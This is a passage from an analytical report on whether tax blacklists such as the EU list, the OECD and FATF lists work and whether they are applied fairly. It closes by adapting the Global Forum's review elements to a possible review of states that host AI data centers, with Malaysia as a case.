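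Collin found little effect on tax transparency that he could distinguish from chance. Crossing the threshold raised the estimated probability of committing to automatic exchange by 19 points and of joining the multilateral convention by 36, but both estimates have large margins of error. Only about 70 to 80 of the 194 jurisdictions in the sample are close enough to the threshold to count, so the method could reliably detect only jumps of roughly 50 to 65 points or more in the average outcomes. The study could therefore have missed a moderate effect on laws.

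Crossing the threshold had a clear effect on membership of the Inclusive Framework, the OECD forum whose members promise to adopt its minimum standards against profit shifting. It raised the chance of joining by 54 percentage points, or 70 once Collin controlled for differences in income. The effect was already large in the summer of 2017, months before the EU published its first list and before any penalties existed, so governments were responding to the screening and the threat of being listed.

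As a check, Collin compared screened and unscreened jurisdictions over time. He estimated that screening raised the probability of joining the forum by about 30 percentage points, which implies that roughly 17 of the 137 members joined because of the EU. He treats this figure as indicative, because the forum had existed for only a few months before the screening began, which left little earlier trend to compare.

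Screened jurisdictions were also much more likely to have had their special tax regimes examined and to have no harmful ones left. Part of this result is automatic, because Collin counted a jurisdiction as a success only if the EU or the OECD had examined its regimes, and selecting a jurisdiction for screening led the EU to examine them. A country with harmless but unexamined regimes would count as a failure.

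These results go up to early 2020. Collin's *The Impact of Tax Blacklisting*, a 2023 World Bank paper, revisited the question with similar methods and found only limited improvements in tax governance four years after the list began. This makes it less likely that the 2020 study was done too early to capture the reforms governments had promised.

### Answers to requests

Collin's 2020 study also covers the Global Forum's ratings, which depend partly on what jurisdictions do in practice. In his main comparison, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a rating of Largely Compliant or better by 60 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 17 points to just over 100. When he used only the threshold for stability, the increase fell to 23 points and could easily have been chance. He suggests the EU's attention may have affected different kinds of jurisdiction differently.

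Ratings have clearly risen more recently. In November 2025 the Global Forum had fully reviewed 129 jurisdictions, and 88% of them were rated Compliant or Largely Compliant (RegFollower, 2025). By late July 2026 the share was 91% of 135, which means the number with one of those two ratings rose from 113 or 114 to 123. Only six reviews were new, and one of them rated Gabon Non-Compliant, so the Global Forum must have upgraded at least four already reviewed jurisdictions in under nine months.

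Belize, Vanuatu, the Seychelles, and Antigua and Barbuda were all on one of the EU's two lists when their ratings were upgraded. That fits the idea that the EU list gives governments a reason to seek an upgrade. The evidence would be more convincing if somebody had compared these four with jurisdictions that had equally poor ratings and no EU deadline.

Tax authorities also use exchange of information on request more than they used to. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Global Forum members together made almost 29,000 requests in 2023. These figures aren't directly comparable, but low use is no longer a good reason to doubt that exchange on request deters evasion.

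### Where the hidden money went

The 2009 campaign gives the best evidence on hidden money because havens signed more than 300 treaties between the G20 summit in April and the end of that year. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) tested whether depositors reacted in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*.

Johannesen and Zucman used confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects data from central banks. The figures show, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks. They cover 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, in every quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. Johannesen and Zucman compared pairs of home country and haven that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, before and after signature. They allowed for permanent differences between pairs, such as distance, and for events that affected all pairs, such as the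 financial crisis.

A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. If French residents had $100 million in Swiss banks, about $11 million would leave after France and Switzerland signed. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that had no personal income tax to evade, so the effect on tax evaders was larger. If evaders owned half of the money, as the study assumes, they withdrew about 22% of theirs. Most of the hidden money stayed, probably because many evaders thought a treaty that only allowed requests about named suspects was unlikely to expose them.

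Very little of the money that moved seems to have gone home. Havens held about $2.7 trillion in foreign deposits throughout 2007 to 2011, but its distribution changed:

- Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the standard, and its deposits fell by about 15%.
- Cyprus signed two, and its deposits rose by about 60%.
- Jersey lost about $100 billion.
- Hong Kong gained about $65 billion.

The regressions show the same pattern. Each treaty France signed with a haven raised French deposits by 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with France, but did not raise them in havens that already had one.

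Some havens also applied the EU's Savings Directive at the time. A bank in Jersey, for example, withheld 35% of a French depositor's interest, and Jersey passed three quarters of that tax to France without naming the depositor. Money moved only to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country and did not apply the directive. Deposits in those havens rose by 1.8% for each extra treaty the depositor's country signed with another haven.

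The study opens with an example of how this worked. After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information in August 2009, somebody taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing what to do with two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised to share information with France. She brought the money back to France only after newspapers published the conversations.

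Johannesen and Zucman tested whether havens that signed treaties were losing business anyway. Deposits had not been growing more slowly in the pairs of havens and depositor countries that later signed. Treaties also had no effect on deposits between banks. Personal tax evasion does not drive these deposits, but a general decline would have reduced them. These checks make the 11% figure fairly credible. The evidence on displacement is a little weaker, because the effect could no longer be identified once the regressions allowed for every yearly change in each haven and each depositor country.

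The data are also limited to bank deposits, whereas about three quarters of foreigners' wealth in Switzerland was in shares and bonds. They assign each account to the company that holds it, so a French resident's account in the name of a Panamanian company is recorded as Panamanian. Almost a quarter of all deposits in havens were recorded as belonging to another haven. Swiss deposits recorded this way fell after Switzerland signed treaties with countries that are not havens, but not after it signed one with Panama, so the real owners were probably people elsewhere.

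Johannesen and Zucman's data end in 2011, when the Global Forum had only just begun its peer reviews. Their study therefore tests the OECD's earlier list, which havens could get off by signing twelve treaties, and not the reviews. Each haven had a reason to stop at twelve, and almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that one agreement covering all havens at once would work better than treaties signed one at a time.

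Automatic exchange came closer to that. Collin's 2020 paper sums up the results of several research teams that had studied its effects by 2019. Once two jurisdictions exchange data automatically, assets move out of the haven, but it is unclear how much of the money comes home. Deposit data do not show whether an owner who closes an account declares the money, buys a flat with it or moves it to a country that does not take part.

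The EU list has an even weaker record of reducing offshore wealth and profit shifting. Collin's 2023 paper found no clear effect on either, largely because the EU had not targeted most of the jurisdictions that host the wealth and profits. *Effective Tax Blacklists* (Laffitte and Montagner, 2025), a report for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, found that multinationals reported only about 1% of their foreign profits in jurisdictions on the EU list, and that the share did not grow over time. Even stopping all profit shifting to those jurisdictions would barely change total profit shifting.

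### What companies and investors did

Companies might respond to a list even if governments do not. *Name and shame?* (Polakova, 2018) studied share prices around 5 December 2017, when the EU published its first list. Companies with subsidiaries in listed jurisdictions lost value. The losses were larger if the listing came as a surprise, if the company avoided tax aggressively or if it was a retailer, perhaps because investors feared a consumer boycott. The final version, published in 2020 under the name Rusina, put the total loss at $56 billion, according to Laffitte and Montagner. They compare this with a loss of at least $112 billion after the announcement of the global minimum tax.

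The EU had not yet agreed on any tax penalties in December 2017, so investors must have been reacting to the publicity or to penalties they expected later. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so the reaction is not evidence that any company closed a subsidiary. Other news that day might also have affected the same multinationals.

Laffitte and Montagner studied how companies behaved in France, which has had its own list since 2010. About 15% of French firms in their data had ownership links to a listed jurisdiction, compared with about 60% for a broader set of tax havens. Links to the jurisdictions on the 2011 list did not decline in later years. Links to listed jurisdictions fell overall only because France took some countries off its list. The study has no comparison group, so the links might have grown without the list.

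Ecuador had more success taxing the firms themselves. From 2015 it charged a surtax on firms whose ultimate owners were in a blacklisted jurisdiction. Laffitte and Montagner report that Brounstein and colleagues (2025) found an almost complete switch to owners in other countries. Some of these moves may have been only on paper, but the firms also declared higher profits and owed more tax, so Ecuador gained revenue. As with FATCA, the companies facing the penalty could escape it by changing their own behaviour.

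### The grey list for money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has published lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering since 2000. The milder list, known as the grey list, covers countries that have agreed to fix their defects under FATF supervision. It is a useful comparison because the FATF does not prescribe penalties for these countries, but banks may impose them anyway.

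Suppose a bank in Frankfurt processes euro payments for a bank on the hypothetical island and earns €40,000 a year from it. If the FATF puts the island on its grey list, the Frankfurt bank may check the payments more closely. If the checks cost €60,000 a year, it will want to charge more or close the account. The island's importers and exporters then have trouble paying their bills, even though no government has ordered the Frankfurt bank to do anything.

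The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. According to Collin's 2020 paper, she found that countries on the grey list were significantly more likely to make money laundering a crime. Laffitte and Montagner report that Morse, as well as Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund in 2021, found that grey-listing reduced capital flows.

Three other studies in the same review have different findings. Kudrle (2009) found no consistent effect of the OECD and FATF lists on banking investment. Balakina and colleagues (2017) found no such effect of FATF listing on cross-border flows, and Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) found no such effect of the grey list on financial flows.

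The studies cover different lists, periods and kinds of money, which could explain part of the disagreement. The FATF is also more likely to grey-list countries with weak banks and corrupt governments, which investors may be leaving anyway. A study that doesn't allow for this will attribute the whole outflow to the list. According to the EU Tax Observatory, Balakina and colleagues tested for a related problem, that the volume of financial transactions might affect which countries are listed. Laffitte and Montagner conclude that the economic effects of blacklists are real but often modest, which seems about right.

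The FATF may still have more influence on laws than the tax lists. IFC Review's *The Big Debate* attributes a blacklist's success to the stigma of the offence, the sanctions that follow and the legitimacy of the list. It compares Liechtenstein's responses to two lists in the early 2000s. The FATF accused Liechtenstein of facilitating money laundering and could credibly threaten severe sanctions, and Liechtenstein gave in quickly. It responded more slowly to the OECD and was still on the OECD's list of uncooperative havens in 2002. Both lists concerned the same country in the same years, so differences between countries cannot explain the result, although the FATF's demands may have been easier to meet.

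A government's reaction also depends on who its customers are. Laffitte and Montagner cite work by Jason Sharman, who found that the Cayman Islands and Mauritius reformed before they had lost any business. Both relied on institutional investors such as pension funds, which worry about their reputation. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which relied more on individuals, acted only after its listing had caused losses.

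### Vietnam, Panama, Belize and Russia

The EU's recent decisions cover one jurisdiction that it removed from its blacklist quickly, one that it removed slowly, one that got a better rating and one whose government has not changed its behaviour.

| Jurisdiction | Latest period on the EU list | Main reason | Position since 9 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | February to October 2026 | Non-Compliant rating | Monitoring list, awaiting a new rating |
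| Panama | February 2020 to October 2026 | Low rating, then also its exemption for foreign income | Monitoring list, awaiting a new rating |
| Belize | October 2023 to February 2024 | Partially Compliant rating | On neither list |
| Russia | Since February 2023 | Special regime for international holding companies | EU list |

Ministers removed Vietnam from the monitoring list on 10 October 2025 (EY, 2025), and the Global Forum published a Non-Compliant rating for Vietnam a month later. According to RegFollower, the main faults were that Vietnam took too long to answer its partners, did not protect their information well enough and could not fully use its tax authority's powers on their behalf.

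Vietnam loses little by correcting these faults. Its economy depends on factories and farms, and few people there profit when the government is slow to answer foreign tax offices. European companies own some of the factories and buy much of their output, so the government had good reason to avoid a label that might worry investors.

Vietnam also got help, funded by the EU. In July 2026, according to Vietnam Investment Review (2026), staff from the Global Forum's secretariat spent five days with the finance ministry, the tax department and the central bank. They reviewed the rules on ownership, accounting and bank records and how officials handled requests. Vietnam adopted two reforms on beneficial ownership.

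Panama had much more to lose from reform. Its exemption for foreign income helped attract holding companies, and many Panamanian lawyers and company agents depend on that business. Ministers first objected to the exemption in October 2021, and Panama did not change it until 2026. In all, Panama spent more than six and a half years on the list.

The penalties grew during that time. Germany first named Panama in its ordinance in December 2021, so under the German act's timetable, German companies lost the deduction for payments to Panama in 2025. This may have contributed to the change, although Panama's government had held out for years and might also have had domestic reasons for giving in.

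Eunews (2026) reports that Panama also received a new positive assessment from the Global Forum. The Brussels Times mentions only a new review, which fits better with Panama's place on the monitoring list.

Belize got off the EU list itself in four months by promising to seek a new review, then took more than two years to get the better rating that cleared it. Better records have some cost for Belize because it has an offshore company business to protect, but the EU did not ask it to close that business. As a developing country, Belize could also get training from the Global Forum and technical assistance from the Commission, which offers it to jurisdictions under EU review (European Commission, 2025).

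Russia is different because the EU has little business left there to threaten. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its tax talks with the EU stalled, and the EU imposed sanctions far heavier than any consequence of the tax list. Russia would also gain almost nothing by giving up the regime the EU objects to, which lets foreign holding companies move their registration to Russia at low tax. The regime is more useful to the Russian government now that many Russian-owned companies are unwelcome in Europe.

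Listing plausibly works where a government depends on European business, can reform cheaply and gets help, and Russia's case is hard to explain otherwise. But four cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. Vietnam met all three, so it is unclear whether it would have reformed as quickly without the training or without the listing.

Reform after listing doesn't prove that listing caused it. Ministers list a jurisdiction when it is doing badly and remove it when it has improved or promised to, so every jurisdiction that leaves will look like a success for the list. Some would have reformed anyway. Vietnam had already introduced rules on beneficial ownership, though it had not yet enforced them, when the Global Forum published the country's rating three months before the EU listed it.

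Other bodies were asking for similar changes. The FATF, which also wants countries to know who really owns companies, kept Panama on its grey list from 2019 to 2023 and added Vietnam in June 2023. A Vietnamese official who drafted a beneficial ownership law in 2026 may have had the FATF, the EU or the Global Forum's next review in mind. Public opinion may also have an influence. A 2025 study by Roland and colleagues, cited by Laffitte and Montagner, found that blacklisting had modest positive effects on public opinion in the listed countries and might add to pressure for reform over the medium term.

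Looking only at listed jurisdictions can also miss some of the effect, because it leaves out governments that change their laws to avoid being listed. Collin's clearest result concerns governments that acted during the 2017 screening, before the EU had listed any jurisdiction.

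## Which states escape listing, and whether that is fair

Some governments have stayed off the EU list without meeting its criteria. The United States does not apply the Common Reporting Standard, and Türkiye has repeatedly missed deadlines since 2020. The EU doesn't screen its own members. Of the eight jurisdictions on the list since October 2026, seven are small islands or island groups and the other is Russia.

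### The United States and its territories

Criterion 1.1 asks for automatic exchange with every EU member state. The United States offers a partial substitute through its FATCA agreements, in which it promised to work toward sending partner governments as much data as it receives. It still sends much less. In *Geopolitics trumps EU tax haven blacklist*, Herweg, then a tax adviser to the Left party's group in the German parliament, wrote that the US shared no account balances, little on capital gains and nothing on beneficial owners. The US demands all of these from foreign banks.

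Suppose the dentist with the $1 million account lives in France and moves the money to an American bank. If the account is in her own name, France will probably learn about the $50,000 of interest, but if it is in the name of a Delaware company she controls, France won't learn that the account is hers. A Singapore bank applying the Common Reporting Standard would have to find out who controls such a shell company and report her.

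At first the EU didn't have to decide whether to list the US, because until the end of June 2019 a jurisdiction could fail one transparency criterion without being listed for it. Herweg thinks ministers chose that date to spare themselves a diplomatic embarrassment. Valère Moutarlier, a senior Commission official, told a European Parliament committee that the US had until then to adopt the standard, according to International Adviser's *EU puts US on the clock for tax blacklist*. The US did not adopt it. By Herweg's count it failed two criteria, because it had also not ratified the amended multilateral convention and still lacked an equivalent agreement with Croatia.

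Some ministers raised the matter later that year, according to IFC Review's *European Union adds UAE and Switzerland to tax whitelist*. Simmons & Simmons note that the EU nevertheless concluded that the US could be regarded as meeting the conditions on automatic exchange and exchange on request. The US had not adopted the standard in the meantime, so the EU must have changed its interpretation of the criterion.

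The OECD's criteria for its own planned list leave similar room. Knobel, in *The US can be blacklisted under the OECD's new rules*, describes how the OECD began to require that the multilateral convention be in force, then added an alternative, a "sufficiently broad treaty network", which it never defined. The US was the only major country without the amended convention in force. The Tax Justice Network, the campaign group against tax havens that Knobel writes for, argues that the OECD wanted a rule on automatic exchange that would catch the Bahamas and spare the US. This claim about motive is hard to prove, but the suspicion is understandable because only one major country needs the alternative.

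The EU's decision can be defended on practical grounds, since European tax offices receive some American data every year and can request more under their treaties, and the Global Forum rates the US Largely Compliant. But anyone defending the decision by what Europe receives should also consider how much money is involved. Herweg cites the Tax Justice Network's ranking at the time, which ranked the US the world's second-largest contributor to financial secrecy.

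American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands are all on the EU list, and they depend on Washington to arrange the automatic exchange of information they lack. In 2017, EU officials put their questions about American Samoa in the questionnaire for the US, and the letter on the listing of American Samoa and Guam was addressed to the American authorities (Council of the EU, 2017).

Steven Mnuchin, then US Treasury secretary, objected on the day the EU published its first list. He wrote that the EU was duplicating the work of the G20 and the OECD, and that Global Forum reviews already counted the territories as part of the US (Carnegie 2018, *US slams EU tax haven blacklist*). If the territories belong with the US, the EU could have treated them alike by either clearing or listing them all, but it listed the territories and cleared the US.

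In December 2025 the US Treasury described new arrangements for sending account data from Guam and the US Virgin Islands through the US treaty network. The Code of Conduct Group welcomed them but still wants formal agreements with member states, according to the Council of the EU. Guam could then leave the EU list by joining the American system, even though it falls short of the Common Reporting Standard. The US Virgin Islands would remain listed for their three harmful tax regimes.

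Palau, by contrast, is on the list because it has not joined the amended convention. For the American territories, the Group accepted the unamended convention together with US tax treaties. A sensible reason for the difference is that France can ask Washington for a bank record in Guam but probably has no treaty under which to ask Palau for one. Palau is also free to sign the amended convention. But according to Knobel, the original convention excluded developing countries, so a small new state like Palau never had the alternative that the Group accepted for Guam.

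### Why the EU does not screen its members

In its *Questions and answers on the EU list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions* (2020), the European Commission explains why the list leaves out EU member states. It describes the list as a tool against threats from outside the EU and says member states already comply fully with the criteria. It adds that they are bound by EU tax directives, that the Code of Conduct Group monitors their tax regimes, and that the Commission can investigate illegal state aid.

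Some of this is convincing. The Commission can take a member state to court for ignoring a directive, but it cannot do this to Panama. The Global Forum also reviews EU members by the same procedure as other jurisdictions.

The claim of full compliance is harder to accept, because the EU has never screened its own members. The Tax Justice Network (2017) tried to do the screening itself and found that 60 jurisdictions outside the EU failed the criteria, though it thought only 41 of them should be listed. It also found that six members belonged on the list: Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which was still a member. It admitted that its judgement on fair taxation was "necessarily subjective", because only the Code of Conduct Group had the data.

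A year later the campaigners estimated that listed jurisdictions supplied 1% of the financial secrecy that EU states faced, while financial centres inside the EU supplied 34% (reproduced in Tax Research UK's *EU tax haven blacklist is not working*, 2018). These figures depend on the campaign's own definition of secrecy. But Paul Tang, who chaired the European Parliament's tax subcommittee, gave a similar figure for company taxes, saying that listed countries accounted for 2% of corporate tax avoidance (European Parliament's *EU tax haven blacklist not catching worst offenders*). Laffitte and Montagner's finding on multinationals' profits was also close to that.

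In January 2021 the European Parliament voted 587 to 50 for a resolution that called the system "confusing and ineffective" and asked for EU member states to be screened, according to its *EU tax haven blacklist is not catching the worst offenders*. The ministers who decide on the list have not agreed to the screening.

The Group's treatment of investment funds suggests that it checks member states less broadly than other jurisdictions. In early 2026 Slovenia notified the Group of a special tax rate for the income of investment funds. The Group decided not to assess it because it had not so far dealt with the taxation of funds in member states (Council of the EU). Yet it checks funds in the Cayman Islands and three other offshore centres every year. The cases differ, since those checks concern supervision and real activity rather than tax rates, but Caymanian officials could still object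 that the Group has not examined funds in Luxembourg.

Outsiders also struggle to learn how the Group reaches such decisions, because it meets behind closed doors. *Inside the EU Code of Conduct Group* (2021), an academic book, draws on more than 2,500 unpublished documents obtained with the help of EU transparency law. The American reply of February 2018 to the Group's letter became public only in August 2021, and only in part (Council of the EU's *Responses to the letter by the Code of Conduct Group*, 2021).

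### Türkiye and the missing partner

In February 2020 EU ministers gave Türkiye until the end of the year to exchange account data with every member state. A year later it was still not exchanging data with six of them. Ministers set a new deadline of June 2021, and Türkiye promised to begin exchanging data with all members with which it had diplomatic relations. By October 2022 it was doing so with all but one member state. Ministers expressed regret about the remaining gap then and at each of the next seven revisions, up to February 2026 (Council of the EU). In October 2026 Türkiye was still on the monitoring list.

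The Council's conclusions don't name the member state that isn't getting tax data from Türkiye, but it is almost certainly Cyprus, whose government Türkiye does not recognise. Sending the data would mean dealing with that government. The obstacle is therefore a territorial dispute that tax officials can't settle, and Türkiye doesn't seem to be protecting depositors as a tax haven would. Listing Türkiye would disrupt trade with a large economy, probably without getting Cyprus its data.

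This is a good reason for an exception, but it is not among those the EU has published. The Commission says extensions go to countries with constitutional obstacles, such as having no government, to some developing countries, and to countries hit by events such as hurricanes. It also says that jurisdictions in similar situations always get equal treatment. Fiji failed to meet its commitments, went onto the blacklist in March 2019 and stayed there for almost seven years. Türkiye has had more chances than Fiji, and ministers kept it on the milder list in February 2026 even though Cyprus then held the Council's presidency.

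### Who bears the listings

Tax blacklists have tended to name the smallest jurisdictions and ignore the biggest players, according to Lips and Cobham (2017). Namibia, which was on the EU's first list, rejected the label, saying a tax haven gives tax holidays to money from abroad and "Namibia does not do that" (Tax Justice Network). Herweg agrees that Namibia had no features of a haven and says the listing hurt it considerably.

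Small financial centres have a different complaint. In IFC Review's *How Credible Are Tax Haven Blacklists?*, a collection of views from the industry and its critics, one contributor called blacklists "an anti-competitive measure against small IFCs" (international financial centres). On this view, the EU treats a low tax rate as economic policy in Ireland but as a problem in Barbados.

The Tax Justice Network and offshore centres both call the EU's list uneven, but they want opposite remedies. The EU listed 17 jurisdictions, while the Tax Justice Network would have listed 41, plus some EU member states. An offshore centre would prefer a shorter list or none. A longer list would treat states more equally, but it would also hurt more of them, including some that compete with Panama for the same clients.

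Fairness also depends on who wrote the rules. The Tax Justice Network refused to list poorer countries on the OECD-based criteria alone because those countries had "no effective voice" in the OECD's work. According to the Commission, the test for jurisdictions without a corporate tax began as an EU criterion, which the OECD later adopted. Its requirement of real activity is reasonable, but the test covers only jurisdictions outside the EU, so EU governments wrote a rule that they would not have to meet.

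Lyla Latif, a law scholar at the University of Nairobi, traces the problem back a century in taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*. Because most other countries were colonies, the US and European states were almost the only participants when the League of Nations discussed taxing rights in the 1920s. They gave the state where a company or person is resident priority over the state where the income arises. The OECD kept that priority when it took over the subject in the 1960s.

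The reviews are also a lot of work for a small government. The British Virgin Islands, with fewer than 50,000 people, are seeking an in-depth review. They also answer yearly questions on whether companies, partnerships and investment funds follow the rules, and the Global Forum separately assesses their automatic exchange of information. Mnuchin's complaint about duplication fits them far better than the US. The Group has tried to reduce the burden by attaching its partnership questions to the OECD forum's questionnaire. The British Virgin Islands also earn fees from their company register, so they can afford compliance staff more easily than Palau can.

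The Commission replies that the EU left out the 48 least developed countries from the start, gave developing countries without a financial centre more time, and held hundreds of meetings and calls with the governments it screened. In 2022, for example, the Group noted progress by Botswana, a developing country without a financial centre that was still waiting for a new Global Forum review (Council of the EU). These are real concessions, but they didn't protect every poor country, as Namibia's listing shows.

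Defenders of the Global Forum can add that its members have equal formal standing when they approve reports. But a state that joins now must still accept standards that others had already written.

The best reply to the charge of unfairness is probably that the EU published its criteria a year before its first list. Lips and Cobham saw this as a break with earlier lists, whose criteria had been opaque. Publication also let the Tax Justice Network run its own test. Without it, critics could not show that the US fails a criterion and is treated leniently.

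### A rival convention at the United Nations

Many governments that had little say in the OECD's rules now want the United Nations to write new ones. African countries first proposed a UN tax convention in 2022, according to National Herald's *Fossil fuel firms may face global climate tax under proposed UN framework*. A 2024 resolution launching the process passed by 125 votes to nine, with 46 abstentions (Internazionale's *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo*, 2026). The US and Argentina voted against it, and European countries abstained.

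The result would be a framework convention, which sets principles and creates bodies that can agree on details later, like the climate convention of 1992. Two protocols are planned alongside it, one on taxing digital services sold across borders and the other on preventing and settling tax disputes. Latif says the OECD's rules let a state tax an online seller only if the seller has a permanent establishment there, whereas the UN approach depends on where the users are. States negotiating a compute agreement would face much the same choice when deciding which state to count a chip under.

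The US left the UN tax talks in February 2025, and the other governments carried on, according to Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*. Eurodad is a network of European campaign groups on debt and development. Its tax coordinator, Tove Maria Ryding, welcomed talks without American dominance and said that American companies would have to follow the rules of the countries where they do business. That is plausible for India or Brazil, but a company might stop selling in a small market whose taxes it disliked.

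The sixth negotiating session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 10 December. According to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*, three more sessions should follow in the first half of 2027, before a September vote that needs only a simple majority. Governments would then have to ratify the text.

By early 2026 negotiators had removed a plan for a global register of assets and softened the language on fossil fuel profits, National Herald reported. The larger dispute is over how the parties would make decisions once the convention is in force. The African Group wants a simple majority, Pinner (2026) reported in *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions*. Some governments also support an obligation to renegotiate existing tax treaties to fit the convention, according to Pinner's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*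 (2026). Together, these two proposals would let a majority reopen treaties that European states negotiated one by one, which gives those states a reason not to ratify.

A UN convention would answer the complaint about who writes the rules, but it might not change who gets listed. A government could meet every obligation under the convention and still be on the EU list the next February. Valori points out that the UN has little power to enforce what it adopts, and reports fears of a "tax jungle" in which richer and poorer countries apply different rules and companies reject any rule that taxes them twice.

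### Whom the pressure reaches

The comparison between FATCA and the EU list is the strongest evidence that power decides the exceptions. When the US demanded account data under FATCA, European banks gave in because they needed American securities. The US government did not give in when the EU demanded account data from it. According to Herweg, it was in no hurry because it expected the EU to back down rather than add to their quarrels over trade, climate and Iran. Penalties on payments to the US would also have hurt many European companies.

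Whether a government gives in seems to depend on how much it would lose compared with the states pressing it, and on whether those states are willing to accept their share of the losses. Size alone doesn't explain it. South Korea was on the first EU list, promised changes and came off within weeks. Switzerland is rich and was the best-known home of secret accounts, but its banks couldn't do without the American market. Panama, much smaller than either, held out for years.

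In 2018 EU members agreed to extend screening to three large states, Russia, Mexico and Argentina, according to the Commission. Of the three, only Russia is on the list. Ministers added it only after it invaded Ukraine, when the EU had little goodwill with Russia left to protect.

Pressure does not work only on dependent states. Many governments adopted automatic exchange because they wanted the data, and a list had little to do with it. EU members are exempt from the EU's list less because of their independence than because they write it. But the US, which hosts more AI compute than any other state, has so far faced no penalty for staying outside the Common Reporting Standard.

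Guam is dependent, yet the pressure has failed there for nearly nine years. The EU can make business harder for companies in Guam, but only the US Treasury can arrange the exchange the EU wants, and the listing does the Treasury very little harm.

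## What a review of data-center host states would examine

The Global Forum's ten elements test whether records exist, whether the authority can get them and whether it passes them on. A review of host states could check the same three things for chips. The elements in this table are adapted from the tax standard as an illustration. They are not an existing proposal, although published plans for chip registers cover several of them.

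| Head | Element | What a host state would have to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| A. The information is available | A.1 Chips | A register lists the AI chips on its territory by type, number, serial number and building |
| | A.2 Owners | Records identify who ultimately owns the chips, even behind shell companies |
| | A.3 Users | Operators record who uses the chips and how much |
| B. The authority can get it | B.1 Powers | An authority can demand these records despite confidentiality clauses |
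| | B.2 Checks | Inspectors can enter a data center and compare the records with the chips |
| C. The authority exchanges it | C.1 Legal basis | Laws and agreements allow it to send the information abroad |
| | C.2 Timing | It sends the information often enough to be useful |
| | C.3 Confidentiality | Only those entitled to the information see it |

The reviewers would assess the host state's reporting system rather than count its chips. Global Forum assessors likewise check whether the law requires banks to keep records and whether anyone enforces it, but they don't inspect accounts to see whether the records are right. A few officials can do such a review on a short visit, whereas a full chip count would need a permanent inspectorate.

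### Does the host state know what it hosts?

A host state is in the best position to know what its data centers contain, but Malaysia shows that it may never have asked. Its government has approved 117 data center projects, and 55 have begun operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked the United States for a list of Nvidia chip buyers, partly to enforce American export rules, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, so Malaysia lacked the records rather than refusing to share them.

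Malaysia is planning a law that would make data centers disclose their electricity use and how many GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) they import. The GPU requirement would cover only those subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), so chips made without American technology would go unreported. Ministers expect to introduce the bill in parliament in 2027. On the Global Forum's scale, Malaysia's law on A.1 would probably be rated Not in Place today, and Needs Improvement if the bill passed in this form.

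A case in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, shows why owners and users need separate elements. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Singapore-based Megaspeed International, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data center of the Malaysian group YTL. Megaspeed says it takes its US export obligations seriously, and in late November Malaysian agencies were still checking the facts. If the report is right, a list of buildings would identify YTL and a company register would identify Speedmatrix and Megaspeed, but only customer records would identify Alibaba.

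Malaysia's trade ministry did not have details of operators' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post called this understandable, because nobody had required operators to disclose them and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that colocation operators, which rent out space and power for other companies' machines, may not know who the final users are. A rule under A.3 would therefore have to bind the company that runs the chips as well as the colocation operator.

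Host states may need help checking who owns their data center companies. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton's office (2025) published a letter urging the US Commerce Department to help Malaysia screen the beneficial owners of new ones. Such help would resemble the training the Global Forum gives its developing members, although the senator's aim was to stop smuggling to China.

The EU already requires data centers with an IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report on their energy use, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). An H100 in a data center needs roughly one kilowatt, so this threshold equals about 500 chips, compared with 16 in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Operators report energy and water consumption, renewable energy use and waste heat, according to the research firm Uptime Institute. Inspectors could not tell from these figures how many AI chips a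 building holds, because a bank's server hall might have much the same figures as an AI cluster. They could still use the database to decide which large buildings to ask about. The EU scheme also shows that 27 states can agree on a common threshold and form for this industry.

### What the proposed registers would add

Several proposals for a compute agreement would track each chip instead of each building. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register chips in a central database at the factory. The database would record their serial numbers, past owners, declared uses and every transfer between companies or countries. Certified auditors would visit the large sites. The paper warns that the database would be symbolic without credible checks, and it suggests international funding for countries that cannot afford the checks.

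*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a registry. States would share only limited, aggregated information about their data centers and cloud computing. This limited sharing would be easier for a host state to accept, but it would leave A.3 largely unmet.

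Scher and colleagues propose that states file the register, with rules meant to close some obvious loopholes. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, even within its own territory. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an operator could not declare 500 chips scrapped and ship them somewhere else.

*OHGOOD*, a proposal published online, would give the register to an international non-profit body. A host state that distrusts the leading AI powers might prefer this, though the body would have no power to enter buildings.

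A register that records chips as they leave the factory would miss those already sold. Their owners or host states would have to declare them, and an unwilling host could leave some out. This gap would shrink as old chips wear out.

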